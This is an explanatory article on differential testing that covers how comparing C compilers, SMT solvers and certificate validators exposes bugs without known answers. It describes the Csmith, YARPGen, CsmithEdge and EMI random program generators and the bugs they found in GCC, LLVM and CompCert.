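# Differential testing of compilers, SMT solvers and TLS certificate validation, and what it can do for AI-written code

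## How comparing programs reveals bugs without known answers

Differential testing finds bugs by giving the same input to two or more programs that do the same job and investigating any difference in their results. The tester doesn't need a list of correct answers. If two calculators show different results for the same sum, anyone can tell that at least one is faulty without doing the sum.

Researchers and engineers have used differential testing to find hundreds of bugs in C compilers and more than a thousand in SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether logical formulas can be true. They have also found serious security flaws in the code that browsers and other software use to check a website's identity. AI-written code is an obvious next candidate because there is a lot of it and often nobody has worked out what it should output. Whether the method works for AI-written code depends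 on what made it work in the older cases.

### The test oracle problem

Every software test has an input, a program that runs on it, an output, and a way to decide whether the output is correct. Testers call this last part the test oracle, a term that *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) traces to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The other parts are usually easy to get, but the oracle can be harder. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. If it returns false for 1900, a tester can't tell that this is correct without knowing that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

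For most programs, nobody knows the right output in advance, and working it out by hand is slow. A computer can easily generate a million test inputs, but a person who spent one minute checking each output would need almost two years of nonstop work. Barr and colleagues describe checking outputs as the bottleneck of automated testing, a problem still open after nearly four decades of research on generating inputs by machine.

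Random inputs make it even harder to judge whether a program's output is correct. William McKeeman, a compiler engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, called judging the result "the ugliest problem in testing". *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) explains that there is unlikely to be any shortcut for predicting what a randomly generated program should print, so the tester would have to follow the same tedious steps as the machine. A crash is easy to recognize as a bug because it is never the right answer, but wrong output is hard to recognize when it looks like any other output.

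### Compilers, SMT solvers and certificate checks

A C compiler translates programs written in C into machine code that a processor can run. It parses the source text, checks it and converts it into an internal form. The optimiser then rewrites the program to run faster or take less space without changing what it does. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a typical optimisation as an analysis that collects facts about the code, a safety check on whether the rewriting would preserve the code's meaning, and the transformation itself.

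An optimiser can shorten the condition "x equals 0, or x is less than 5" to "x is less than 5", because 0 is less than 5. The same change is wrong for "x equals 0, or x is less than −3", but one version of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, made it. Its safety check compared 0 with −3 as unsigned numbers, and the 32-bit pattern for −3, read without a sign, is a number above four billion. The resulting machine code goes wrong only when x is 0, and the programmer gets no warning of this kind of error, called a miscompilation.

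An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula with variables and decides whether any values of the variables make it true. The "theories" are the rules for the kinds of value involved, such as integers, real numbers or strings of text. If x is an integer, "x is greater than 3 and less than 5" is satisfiable because x can be 4, but "x is greater than 3 and less than 4" is unsatisfiable. If x is a real number, the second formula is satisfiable too, because x can be 3.5. Engineers use solvers to verify other software. They translate "some input drives this program into an error" into a formula, and an answer of "unsatisfiable", if correct, proves that no such input exists. A wrong "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" is called a soundness bug. A tester can often check "satisfiable" by putting the solver's proposed values back into the formula, but "unsatisfiable" has no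 such simple check because it is a claim about every possible value.

TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a client, such as a web browser, and a server. Encryption is of little use if the server belongs to an impostor, so the server presents an X.509 certificate, a signed document that ties a name, such as a web address, to a cryptographic key. The client checks that the name matches the site it meant to reach and that the current date falls within the certificate's validity period. It also follows a chain of signatures from the certificate, usually through one or more intermediate certificates, to an authority it already trusts, and checks that each intermediate certificate is allowed to issue others. Other fields can restrict what a certificate may be used for. The client then accepts or rejects the certificate. If it wrongly accepts one, it may send a user's password to an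 attacker. The rules for making this decision are written in long technical documents, in ordinary prose that a tester can't run as a program to get the right answer.

### A wrong comparison in GCC

In the summer of 2008 the computer scientist John Regehr reported that the C compiler in Ubuntu Linux 8.04 mishandled a very small function. In the form that Yang and colleagues later printed, its body amounts to this:

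```c
signed char x = 1;
unsigned char y = 255;
return x > y;
```

A char in C is a small whole number, normally one byte long. A signed char runs from −128 to 127 and an unsigned char from 0 to 255. The function compares 1 with 255 and should return 0, C's value for "false". In the C standard, *6.3.1.8 Usual arithmetic conversions* requires integer promotion for both operands. ISO's *6.3.1.1 Boolean, characters, and integers* (2005) defines integer promotion, for types this small, as a conversion to the ordinary integer type that keeps the value and its sign. The numbers therefore remain 1 and 255.

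Ubuntu's version of GCC, the standard open-source compiler on Linux, produced code that returned 1. Comparing the raw bytes as signed numbers would give that result, because 255 is stored as eight ones, which represent −1 in a signed byte.

Regehr's bug report, *gcc-4.2.3 on Hardy/ia32 miscompiles simple code*, gives the correct answer as 0 and supports it with the results of other compilers rather than the language standard. Every other compiler returned 0, including two older versions of GCC on the same system and the original GCC 4.2.3, on which Ubuntu's patched version was based. Regehr also warned that miscompiled comparisons of this kind could affect security. In *Bugs introduced in GCC?*, Watson (2008) confirmed the bug for Ubuntu and traced its disappearance to a single later version of the package. A corrected compiler reached users on 22 October 2008.

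### What a disagreement proves

If two programs implement the same specification but give different outputs on the same input, they cannot both be correct, so a tester can detect a bug without knowing the correct output. This reasoning holds only if the input is valid, the specification permits exactly one output for it, and both programs are deterministic, meaning that each always gives the same output for the same input.

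Where those conditions fail, two correct programs may disagree. The C standard assigns no meaning to some operations, called undefined behaviour, and for others it lets the compiler choose among several results. McKeeman counted differences from these sources as false positives, and noted that compilers may also word a required error message differently. A difference is therefore only a discrepancy until someone has investigated its cause, and the discrepancy is benign if the specification allows both results.

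When two programs disagree, testers also can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong, and they tend to suspect the newer one. *Practical Testing of a C99 Compiler Using Output Comparison* (2022) describes how the software company PalmSource compared its new compiler with GCC. The two disagreed on the odd expression `true < 'a'`. The test script reported a bug in the new compiler, but the bug was in GCC, which evaluated the expression as false. It should be true, because in C "true" has the value 1 and the letter "a" usually has the code 97.

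With a third program, testers can take a vote. If two outputs agree and one differs, the program that differs is probably wrong. Yang and colleagues describe this voting as a heuristic, and it fails when the majority shares a mistake. If three programmers write a leap-year function and two forget the exception for century years, the vote on 1900 goes against the only correct program. Chen, Hu and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques* that compilers may share source code or follow similar designs, so most or all of them could produce the same wrong result. Yang and colleagues had never seen two unrelated C compilers produce the same wrong result on one of their tests, but an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson had found many cases where independently written programs failed on the same input.

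A vote among programs is therefore more reliable the more independently the programs were developed. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed reference program highest, a comparison among existing programs second, and agreement among several programs written by one language model lowest. They base this ranking on a conceptual argument and did not measure error rates.

Agreement among all the programs does not prove that their output is correct, because they could all have the same fault. Agreement on one input also does not guarantee agreement on another. For example, a leap-year function that ignores the century rule differs from a correct one in only three years out of every 400, so a tester who tried 1996, 2000 and 2023 would see no discrepancy. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, a 2026 study of tests written by language models, calls a test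 "panel-confirmed" when every program in its panel agrees on the output, and warns that those programs may share hidden defects.

### The origin at Digital

Checking one program against another is older than the name "differential testing". Barr and colleagues credit Davis and Weyuker with the "pseudo-oracle", a second version of a program written by a different team or in a different programming language. Automatically generated test programs are older still. In *Automatic Generation of Test Cases*, Hanford (1970) derived them from a formal description of a language's syntax to see whether software would accept them without error.

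Andy Payne combined the two ideas at Digital in the early days of the company's Alpha processor. Treese's *DEC Compilers* (2020) recalls that about seven C compilers were then running on one early version of the operating system. Payne, a recent hire who had tested hardware designs with random inputs as an intern, wrote a program that generated small C programs and ran each one through all the compilers. When he grew tired of submitting bug reports, he made the program write and submit them too, which caused some consternation among the compiler teams.

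McKeeman and colleagues developed the work further, and the 1998 paper gave the method its name. The method uses cheap computer time in place of human effort. Nearly all of the generated tests produce no difference, so nobody needs to look at them. The system found new compiler bugs every day it ran. One compiler rejected the valid expression `1 == 1 == 1`, and another treated the condition `if (1.1)` as false. A test with ten thousand nested parentheses crashed both the compiler and a server. Most of the bugs were in the compilers Digital used for comparison, but a significant number were in its own.

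McKeeman called getting people to use the system "an even more interesting social challenge" than building it. A team that already has a long list of known bugs gains little from finding more, and developers objected that no customer would ever write such code. McKeeman thought the complaints had some merit, and quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who said on a visit to the group, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman advised using the method on software with few known errors outstanding, and where a new program has to reproduce the behaviour of an old one that is about to be retired. Paul W. (2020), who remembered the controversy, thought opinion turned when fixing one randomly found bug also solved an obscure problem that a customer had been having.

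### What to compare with what

McKeeman compared different compilers with each other. A tester with only one compiler can compile the same program at two settings, such as with the optimiser off and on, and compare what the two resulting programs print. Chen and colleagues tried both methods on GCC and LLVM, running each method for 90 hours on each compiler. Comparing settings was better at exposing bugs related to optimisation, and comparing different compilers was better at exposing other bugs.

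That division is to be expected, since a fault in code that runs at every setting produces the same wrong output each time. Ubuntu's GCC returned 1 for the small function above at all optimisation levels, so comparing its settings would have missed the bug. Comparing versions exposed it, because the older and unpatched ones returned 0. Developers use the same principle when they check a new release against the last one. This can show what has changed, but it misses bugs present in both releases and flags deliberate changes in behaviour as discrepancies.

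Chen and colleagues also tested changing the program while keeping the compiler and the setting the same. They deleted statements that the program never reached on a given input, which cannot change its correct output on that input, and compared the results before and after.

A tester can also work without a second result by choosing the answer first and building the test around it. Lindig (2005) found 13 bugs in C compilers this way. According to Yang and colleagues, the generated programs fill complicated data structures with constants, pass them to a function, and check inside the function that the same constants have arrived. With an SMT solver, a tester can choose x = 4 and then write a formula that 4 satisfies. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", it is wrong. Because this method does not use a second implementation, it is not strictly differential testing, but it can also catch a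 mistake that every existing implementation shares.

The drawback is that the generator can produce only tests whose answers it can predict. To test Fortran compilers, Burgess and Saidi had to restrict their programs so that each assignment ran only once. Yang and colleagues judged Lindig's programs far less varied than those of their own generator, Csmith, which writes programs whose results nobody can predict without running them.

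## Generating random C programs that have only one correct output

Yang and colleagues designed Csmith, their generator of random C programs, so that every program it generates has exactly one correct output under the C standard. If a program had several correct outputs, two compilers could disagree without either having a bug. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from this guarantee, because random C code rarely has a single correct output.

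### Undefined and unspecified behaviour

The 1999 version of the C standard, C99, lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, including dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array, and adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for their type. The standard places no requirements on a program that does any of these things, so a compiler may translate it in any way. Compilers produce faster code by optimising as if undefined behaviour never happens.

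Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson, in *CSMITHEDGE*, give a small example:

```c
void foo(int32_t x) {
    if (x*x < 0) printf("Overflow!\n");
}
```

The type `int32_t` holds signed numbers up to 2,147,483,647. If x is 1,000,000, its square is a trillion, which doesn't fit. An ordinary processor keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the result, which represent −727,379,968. With optimisation off, GCC 7.5.0 and LLVM 11 therefore produce programs that print the message. At the common optimisation level `-O2`, their programs don't print it. A square can be negative only if the multiplication overflows, and signed overflow is undefined, so the optimiser deletes the whole statement. C allows both results, so a tester who compared them would learn nothing about either compiler.

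Undefined behavior also causes bugs outside of tests. Yang and colleagues mention a case from Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code safely. A routine source change made the program shift a 32-bit number by 32 places, which is undefined in C, and the compiler turned a security check into an instruction that does nothing.

C99 also has 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several results and doesn't have to choose the same one each time. For example, a program may evaluate a function's arguments in any order. Suppose `next()` returns 1 on its first call and 2 on its second. Then `subtract(next(), next())` is −1 if the program evaluates the left argument first and 1 if it evaluates the right argument first. A test program may contain unspecified behaviour as long as its output is the same whatever the compiler chooses.

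Yang (2014) recalls in *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers* that when the generator produced programs with more than one correct output, they quickly led to false bug reports. Compiler developers rejected these reports, and the testers lost credibility. The testers then had to repair the generator before reporting anything else, because the next report would almost surely be false too.

A tester could instead generate programs freely and throw away the bad ones. This works for small programs, but in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (2020), Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr expected nearly all large programs made this way to have undefined behaviour. Another option is to avoid the risky parts of the language. Leaving out arrays, for example, prevents programs from reading past the end of one, but it also means the tester can't find bugs in how a compiler handles arrays.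 Yang and colleagues wanted large programs that used many features of C, so they made Csmith analyse each piece of code while generating it.

### How Csmith writes a program

Csmith first creates some struct types, which group several values under one name. It then writes a function named `func_1` from the top down, one statement at a time.

Csmith draws the kind of each statement from a table of probabilities. In the default table that Yang gives, assignments have at least 40% of the weight, if-statements 15% and for-loops 15%. A filter then rejects any kind not allowed at that point in the program, such as a `continue` outside a loop, and Csmith draws again until the filter accepts one.

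If the draw gives an assignment, Csmith needs a variable to assign to. By default it creates a new one only 5% of the time and otherwise picks an existing one. Yang reasoned that a program full of new variables has few connections between them, which gives the optimiser less to analyse and so fewer chances to make a mistake.

If the context doesn't determine a type, Csmith chooses one. It then builds the right-hand side of the assignment by the same procedure. It might choose a division whose operands are the value that a pointer p points to and a variable y. If it chooses to call a function that doesn't exist yet, it writes that function before continuing with the current one.

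The candidate statement is now `x = *p / y`. Csmith updates its record of where each pointer may point and runs its safety checks. If the statement passes, Csmith adds it to the program. If it fails, Csmith discards it, restores its earlier records and tries something else.

After generating `func_1`, Csmith adds a main function that calls it and then prints a checksum of the program's global variables. A checksum is one number calculated from many values, and changing any of them will almost certainly change it. Csmith leaves pointers out of the checksum because memory addresses can differ between two correct translations of the same program. A tester can then compare two compilers by compiling the program with each and comparing the checksums it prints.

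The checksum covers only the final values. If a miscompiled statement stores a wrong value and a later statement overwrites it, the checksum will still be correct. Yang decided against printing checksums as the program runs, partly because the extra code could change how the program is compiled and hide some bugs.

About 10% of Csmith's programs seem to run forever. Yang and colleagues could have prevented this only by restricting the loops that Csmith generates, so they used a time limit instead.

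### How Csmith keeps the code safe

Csmith can't always tell in advance what values an arithmetic operation will receive. It therefore replaces risky operations with calls to small functions, called wrappers, that check the values when the program runs. The wrapper for signed division amounts to this:

```c
int32_t safe_div(int32_t a, int32_t b) {
    if (b == 0 || (a == INT32_MIN && b == -1))
        return a;
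    return a / b;
}
```

The second condition is there because the smallest signed 32-bit number is −2,147,483,648. Dividing it by −1 gives 2,147,483,648, which is one more than the type can hold. When a division would be undefined, the wrapper returns the first operand instead. That result makes no mathematical sense, but every correct compiler has to produce it, which is enough for a test. Wrappers are easy to get wrong. Yang and colleagues examined several existing libraries for safe arithmetic and found that some of the checks used undefined operations themselves.

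Csmith avoids expressions whose value depends on evaluation order by tracking what each piece of code reads and writes. In `p + func()`, where `func` may change `p`, the sum depends on whether the program reads `p` before or after the call, and C doesn't specify which. C does guarantee an order at certain places, called sequence points, such as the end of a complete expression. Csmith keeps one list of the memory locations that the code may have read since the last sequence point and another of those it may have written. Because the call to `func` may write a location that the sum also reads, Csmith discards the call and tries another operand. It can't get stuck, because it can always choose a constant, which reads and writes nothing.

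Pointers need a more elaborate analysis:

```c
int *g;
void f(void) {
    int x = 1;
    g = &x;
}
```

The variable `x` stops existing when `f` returns, but `g` still holds its address. Any use of that address is now undefined, and a running C program has no portable way to check whether the variable behind a pointer still exists. Csmith therefore keeps a list of everything each pointer may point to, including null and variables that no longer exist. It allows the assignment to `g`, but it doesn't let the program read or write through `g` while either of these is on the list.

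Array indices are simpler to keep valid. Csmith generates loops whose counters stay within the array's bounds, and it forces other indices into range by taking a remainder. For an array of ten elements and an unsigned variable `i`, `a[i % 10]` is always valid. Csmith also initializes every variable where it declares it, and never generates a `goto` that skips the initialization.

Loops create a harder problem, because code that was safe when Csmith wrote it can become unsafe later. Yang and colleagues give this example:

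```c
int i;
int *p = &i;
while (...) {
    *p = 3;
    ...
    p = 0;
}
```

When Csmith writes `*p = 3`, p points to i and the statement is safe. The last line of the loop then sets p to null. On the second pass, `*p = 3` writes through a null pointer, which is undefined behavior.

Csmith checks each statement in a loop only against the code before it, then analyses all possible passes through the loop together once the loop is complete. If it finds an unsafe statement, it deletes code from the end of the loop until the program is safe. Yang and colleagues found this about three times faster than analysing the whole program again before adding each statement. Yang's dissertation describes a cruder form of the deletion, in which Csmith removes the unsafe statement and everything after it in the loop. In the example, deleting `p = 0` would have been enough, but finding the smallest deletion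 could take several more rounds of analysis.

### What Csmith leaves out

The 2011 version of Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, memory allocated while the program runs, unions, recursion or function pointers. A union can store different kinds of value in the same piece of memory. Yang had added unions by 2014, along with an analysis that tracks which kind of value the program last stored in each one.

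Floating-point numbers are difficult because compiler optimisations often change the last digits of a result, and compiler developers don't regard this as a bug. Livinskii and colleagues later experimented with them in their own generator. They kept the values between 0.5 and 1, limited the number of operations in a row, and reported only differences above a threshold.

Csmith's programs also depend on choices that the C standard leaves to each compiler but requires it to document. C99 has 114 kinds of this implementation-defined behaviour. The most important is the size of an integer. The sum of 30,000 and 10,000 fits in a 32-bit `int` but overflows the 16-bit `int` of a small microcontroller. Yang and colleagues believed that no generator could avoid all such choices and still produce realistic C code. They sorted the common targets into three groups: those with a 32-bit `int` and a 64-bit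 `long`, those where both have 32 bits, and those with a 16-bit `int` and a 32-bit `long`. Testers can compare compilers only within a group.

Other omissions were deliberate. Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to test the optimiser, so they left out variety that disappears before the code reaches it. For example, compilers strip unnecessary parentheses early, so Csmith doesn't add them and would never have produced McKeeman's test with ten thousand nested parentheses. The group also adjusted some 80 probabilities by hand until they considered the programs' mix of loops, arithmetic and pointers balanced.

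Csmith developed from an earlier generator of about 1,600 lines and grew to about 40,000. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (2025) calls it "a heroic multi-year development effort".

### Tracking values instead of checking them

Csmith's wrappers can hide some compiler bugs. Many optimisations replace a particular pattern of operations, such as an addition followed by a subtraction, with something shorter. If a check surrounds every operation, the optimiser may never detect the pattern, and the test can't reveal a bug in that optimisation.

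Livinskii and colleagues built a generator called YARPGen that needs no wrappers. It calculates the value of every variable while it writes the program. This is possible because all the starting values are fixed and the main 2020 version wrote no loops, so YARPGen knows which way every if-statement will go. When an operation would be undefined for the values it will actually receive, YARPGen replaces it with a similar one that is safe:

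| Operation | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| `-a` | a is the smallest possible value | `+a` |
| `a + b` | the sum doesn't fit | `a - b` |
| `a / b` | b is 0 | `a * b` |

The second replacement works because a sum can overflow only if both numbers have the same sign, and then their difference always fits. Livinskii and colleagues tested their replacements on all possible 4-bit values. They also used the SMT solver Z3 to prove some of them correct for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

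If the starting values were in the same file as the test code, the compiler might do the same calculation and reduce the whole test to a few constants, leaving most of the optimiser unused. YARPGen therefore puts them in two files, which the compiler translates separately.

YARPGen tracks every value in the programs it generates, so it could write the correct output into each test, and testers would not need a second compiler. Livinskii and colleagues chose to compare compilers instead, because testers have to shrink a failing program before reporting it, and each cut could change the correct output.

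YARPGen also varies the style of its code by drawing new probabilities for 23 settings at the start of each run. In one program 85% of the variables might be of type `char`, and in the next only 3%. If a generator used the same probabilities in every run, its programs would differ in detail but look much alike.

Within a program, what Livinskii and colleagues call generation policies make certain patterns more common. One policy limits a stretch of code to a few related operators, such as those that work on individual bits. Others favour constants near the limits of a type, or repeat an earlier expression:

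```c
d = c + (128 * a >> (b % 13));
e = INT_MAX - (128 * a >> (b % 13));
```

An optimiser should calculate the part in parentheses only once, because it is the same in both lines. Independent random choices would hardly ever produce such a repetition, so they would rarely test whether the optimiser does this correctly. The policies led LLVM to apply the kinds of optimisation that YARPGen targets an average of 20% more often, and GCC an average of 40% more often.

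Tracking exact values limited the range of programs the generator could produce. The 2020 version generated no function calls or pointer arithmetic, and its support for loops was only experimental. To keep a loop safe, it checked the first pass and then ensured that every later pass used the same values, for example by filling an array with copies of one number. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2023) presents a newer version that generates more varied loops and triggers loop optimisations significantly more often.

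### Relaxing the rules and filtering afterwards

Even-Mendoza and colleagues kept Csmith but relaxed its rules, which forbid a lot of harmless code. According to earlier research they cite, an average of 29% of the lines in a Csmith program never run. Undefined behaviour in those lines can't affect the output, but Csmith generates each line without information about whether it will run, so it applies its rules to all of them.

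Their tool, CsmithEdge, breaks some of these rules at random. It may leave a variable without a starting value, write through a pointer that could be null, or use an array index without checking it. Four other tools then check the resulting program for undefined behaviour. Three are sanitizers, which add checks to the program and report violations as it runs. The fourth, Frama-C, analyses C source code and is much slower, so CsmithEdge uses it last.

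None of the four tools in this filter detects conflicts over evaluation order, so CsmithEdge never uses programs generated with the rule against them relaxed to look for miscompilations. It can still use such programs to look for crashes, because a compiler should not crash even on a program with undefined behaviour.

CsmithEdge also removes wrappers that turn out to be unnecessary. This is a simplified version of an example from Even-Mendoza and colleagues:

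```c
s = safe_lshift(5, 14);
for (int k = 8; k >= -8; k--)
    t = safe_div(t, k);
```

CsmithEdge changes each wrapper so that it prints a warning when it prevents an undefined operation. It then runs the program once, which is enough because the program takes no input and always does the same thing. Shifting 5 left by 14 places gives 81,920, which fits, so the first wrapper prints nothing and CsmithEdge replaces it with a plain shift. The second wrapper prints a warning when k reaches 0, so CsmithEdge keeps it.

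All this checking slows generation. On the same machine, Csmith produced about 346 usable programs an hour and the first design of CsmithEdge about 105. Even-Mendoza and colleagues then raised the rate to about 215 by checking for undefined behaviour only when two compilers disagreed, since a program that causes no disagreement is of no interest whether or not its behaviour is defined. In a large test campaign, they came across only one program with undefined behaviour that had passed the filter. Frama-C had missed the problem because, to save time, they had limited how many passes of a loop it would analyse.

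### Catching the generator's own mistakes

A generator is a complicated program too, and its bugs can look like compiler bugs. The blog post *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?* estimates that Csmith has about as many bugs per line of code as an average compiler. Even so, Csmith's developers found ten or more compiler bugs for every bug in Csmith. They had to fix each Csmith bug only once, but they had many compilers to test, each with plenty of bugs.

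Csmith can check its own pointer analysis by adding to the programs it generates assertions, which are statements that stop a program if a condition is false. If, according to the analysis, p points to either v1 or v2, Csmith can insert `assert(p == &v1 || p == &v2)`. If the assertion fails, either Csmith or the compiler is wrong. Yang found many errors in the pointer analysis this way. Some facts can't be written as assertions, though. For example, a function can't name its caller's local variables, so it can't assert that a pointer points to one of them.

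The developers also tried to check by hand that each failing program was valid before they reported it. YARPGen's test system can run its programs under a sanitizer for the same purpose. Even-Mendoza and colleagues found another kind of error in Csmith: the two forms of its wrappers should behave identically, but in some cases they didn't. The group corrected them.

Frama-C revealed bugs in Csmith that years of compiler testing had missed. Cuoq, Monate and colleagues, in *Testing static analyzers with randomly generated programs*, tested Frama-C with Csmith's programs. In one test, they made Frama-C work through each program step by step and compared its checksum with the one from a compiled version. In another, they had Frama-C remove all the code that didn't affect the checksum, and checked that the shortened program still printed the same number. These and other tests exposed fifty bugs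 in Frama-C. According to *Randomly Testing a Static Analyzer*, Frama-C also revealed five bugs that had led Csmith to write undefined programs. The compilers had accepted these programs because a compiler doesn't examine a program's meaning as closely as Frama-C does. Cuoq (2011), in *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated*, reports that Csmith's 2.1.0 release fixed a few bugs of this kind.

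One of the errors involved adding 1 to an unsigned number stored in exactly 31 bits. Integer promotion first converts the number to an `int`, because every 31-bit value fits in one. If the number is at its maximum, 2,147,483,647, adding 1 overflows the `int`, and the result is undefined. A 30-bit number is too small to cause this overflow. C would convert a 32-bit number to an unsigned type, where adding 1 to the maximum is allowed and gives 0.

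## What random programs found in C compilers

Yang and colleagues spent three years running Csmith's programs through C compilers and comparing the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested, including several that companies routinely use for safety-critical software, crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

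### The Csmith campaign

Five of the compilers were open source and five were commercial. The eleventh was CompCert, a research compiler whose developers have mathematically proved parts of it correct. Csmith exposed both crashes and miscompilations in each commercial compiler within a few hours. The vendors didn't welcome bug reports from people who weren't paying customers, so Yang and colleagues usually reported only a few bugs to each.

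The testers spent most of their effort on GCC and LLVM, partly because those compilers' developers responded to bug reports. The testers also needed the bugs fixed, because a bug that affects many programs can hide one that affects one program in a million. The LLVM team often fixed a bug within hours.

The final count was 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM. These totals aren't a fair comparison of the two compilers, because the group tested whatever seemed promising rather than giving each compiler equal time. GCC's developers marked 25 of their 79 bugs as release-blocking, their highest priority.

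About two thirds of the bugs in GCC and LLVM were crashes, and the rest were miscompilations. Twenty-three of the bugs, including 11 miscompilations, appeared even at the lowest optimisation level. Programmers who suspect their compiler often turn the optimiser off, but that would not have helped with these bugs.

### Comparing versions, generators and program sizes

The group also ran controlled experiments. In the largest, 20 machines spent about a week and a half compiling one million Csmith programs with ten versions of LLVM and eleven of GCC, each at five optimisation settings. The failure rates of the oldest and newest versions were:

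| Compiler | Crash rate | Miscompilation rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM 1.9 | 4.6% | 0.21% |
| LLVM 2.8 | 0.0022% | 0.0002% |
| GCC 3.0.0 | 9.1% | 0.042% |
| GCC 4.5.0 | 0.0003% | 0.0054% |

The improvement wasn't steady. GCC's crash rate rose again with version 4.0.0, which brought a major change to the compiler's internals, and one intermediate version of LLVM miscompiled about 7.5% of the tests. A high rate can come from a single common bug that makes thousands of programs fail, and Yang and colleagues had no automatic way to tell which bug had caused a given wrong checksum. The falling rates also somewhat overstate how much the newer versions improved. Developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith reported, so its programs would fail less often even if bugs of other kinds remained.

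Crashes are easier to count, because a crashing compiler usually reports which of its internal checks failed. The group therefore used distinct crashes to compare Csmith with four older generators. Each generator ran for a week against the same compilers, on its own identical machine. Csmith caused 86 distinct crashes. Its direct predecessor, an extended version of Randprog, caused 33, Lindig's generator 20, the original Randprog 14 and McKeeman's 9. The comparison was a little unfair to Lindig's generator, which was designed to find miscompiled function calls rather than crashes.

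Yang and colleagues also varied the size of the test programs in a third experiment. Long programs were better at finding bugs, although developers prefer short ones in bug reports. In 24-hour runs, programs with between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens (names, numbers and symbols), averaging 81 KB, found the most bugs. The researchers suggest two reasons. A compiler takes time to start, so a tester gets through more code per hour with fewer, longer programs. A long program also contains many more combinations of language features that might interact badly. Beyond this size, Csmith and the compilers slowed down so much that the number of crashes fell.

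### Where the bugs were

A compiler's front end reads the source code, its middle end optimises the program, and its back end produces the machine code. In GCC, 49 of the bugs were in the middle end, 17 in the back end and none in the front end, with 13 unclassified. In LLVM, the figures were 75, 74 and 10, with 43 unclassified. Yang and colleagues attributed LLVM's front-end and back-end bugs to LLVM being relatively new. The distribution also reflects the generator, which they had designed to test the middle end.

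Among the worst files in both compilers were those that combine several instructions into one. GCC's worst was the file for constant folding, which calculates parts of a program in advance. The most common root cause was an optimisation with a faulty safety check. One LLVM example involves the operator `|`, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever either number has a 1. In outline, the correct optimisation is:

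```
1  if the program contains (x | a) == b
2  and a and b are constants
3  and some bit is 1 in a but 0 in b
4  then replace the comparison with 0
```

For example, `(x | 4) == 3` matches the pattern in line 1, and line 2 holds because 4 and 3 are constants. Line 3 also holds, because 4 is 100 in binary and 3 is 011. The first of those three bits is always 1 in `x | 4` but is 0 in 3, so the two sides can never be equal, and line 4 correctly replaces the comparison with 0.

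Because of a logic error in the safety check, LLVM sometimes made the replacement even when `a` was not a constant. If `a` is a variable holding 2 and `x` holds 1, then `x | a` is 3, and comparing it with 3 should give 1, but the replacement gives 0.

In other cases the safety check was sound but relied on a wrong analysis. LLVM misjudged this loop:

```c
int x;
for (x = 0; x < 5; x++) {
    if (x) continue;
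    if (x) break;
}
printf("%d", x);
```

The program should print 5. Whenever x is not 0, `continue` skips the rest of the loop body, so the program never reaches the `break`. Because of the line with the `break`, LLVM's analysis wrongly calculated that x would be 1 after the loop.

### CompCert

CompCert's developers wrote its optimisations together with machine-checked proofs that they preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues nevertheless found miscompilations in it. One was in this function:

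```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors produced code that returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which the proofs did not cover. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the verified part of the compiler to cover C's integer promotions and similar conversions.

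Two other bugs came from a gap in the proofs' assumptions. When a function needed a lot of memory for its local variables, CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction stores this number in 16 bits, which can't hold anything below −32,768. CompCert's formal description of the processor left out that limit because its developers expected the assembler, which processes the code next, to reject numbers outside the range, as it did.

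By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in the campaign in which Csmith could find no miscompilations. Csmith found middle-end bugs in every other compiler, but none in CompCert's optimiser. CompCert supports only part of C and performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer places for bugs. Even so, a later campaign with a different method also found no bugs in the verified parts, only a few problems in the front end.

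### Deleting code that never runs

Le, Afshari and Su (2014) ran that later campaign, described in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*. Two programs are equivalent modulo inputs (EMI) if they give the same output on every input in a chosen set, even if their outputs differ on other inputs. A tester makes such a pair by deleting statements that a program never reaches on the chosen inputs. Chen and colleagues tested this technique on GCC and LLVM.

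For example, this function returns 15 when n is 5:

```c
int f(int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 3; i++) {
        if (n > 100)
            total = total * n;
        total = total + n;
    }
    return total;
}
```

When the input is 5, the multiplication never runs, because 5 is not greater than 100. If the tester deletes it and leaves the `if` body empty, the function must still return 15. For 200, the original returns 8,040,200 and the shortened version returns 600, but this doesn't matter because the tester only runs both on 5.

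The compiler must produce code that works for every possible n, so each deletion can change how it optimises the program. With the multiplication gone, it could replace the whole loop with `3 * n`, which would have been wrong before. The correct output on the chosen input stays the same after each deletion, so if the output changes, the compiler has a bug.

The method avoids much of the work that went into Csmith, because deleting code that never runs can't introduce undefined behaviour into a run that had none. Le and colleagues wrote their tool, Orion, in about 1,500 lines. They still used Csmith for most of their seeds, since its programs contain plenty of code to delete. The average seed had 4,590 lines, of which 1,327 never ran. Orion made about eight variants of each seed.

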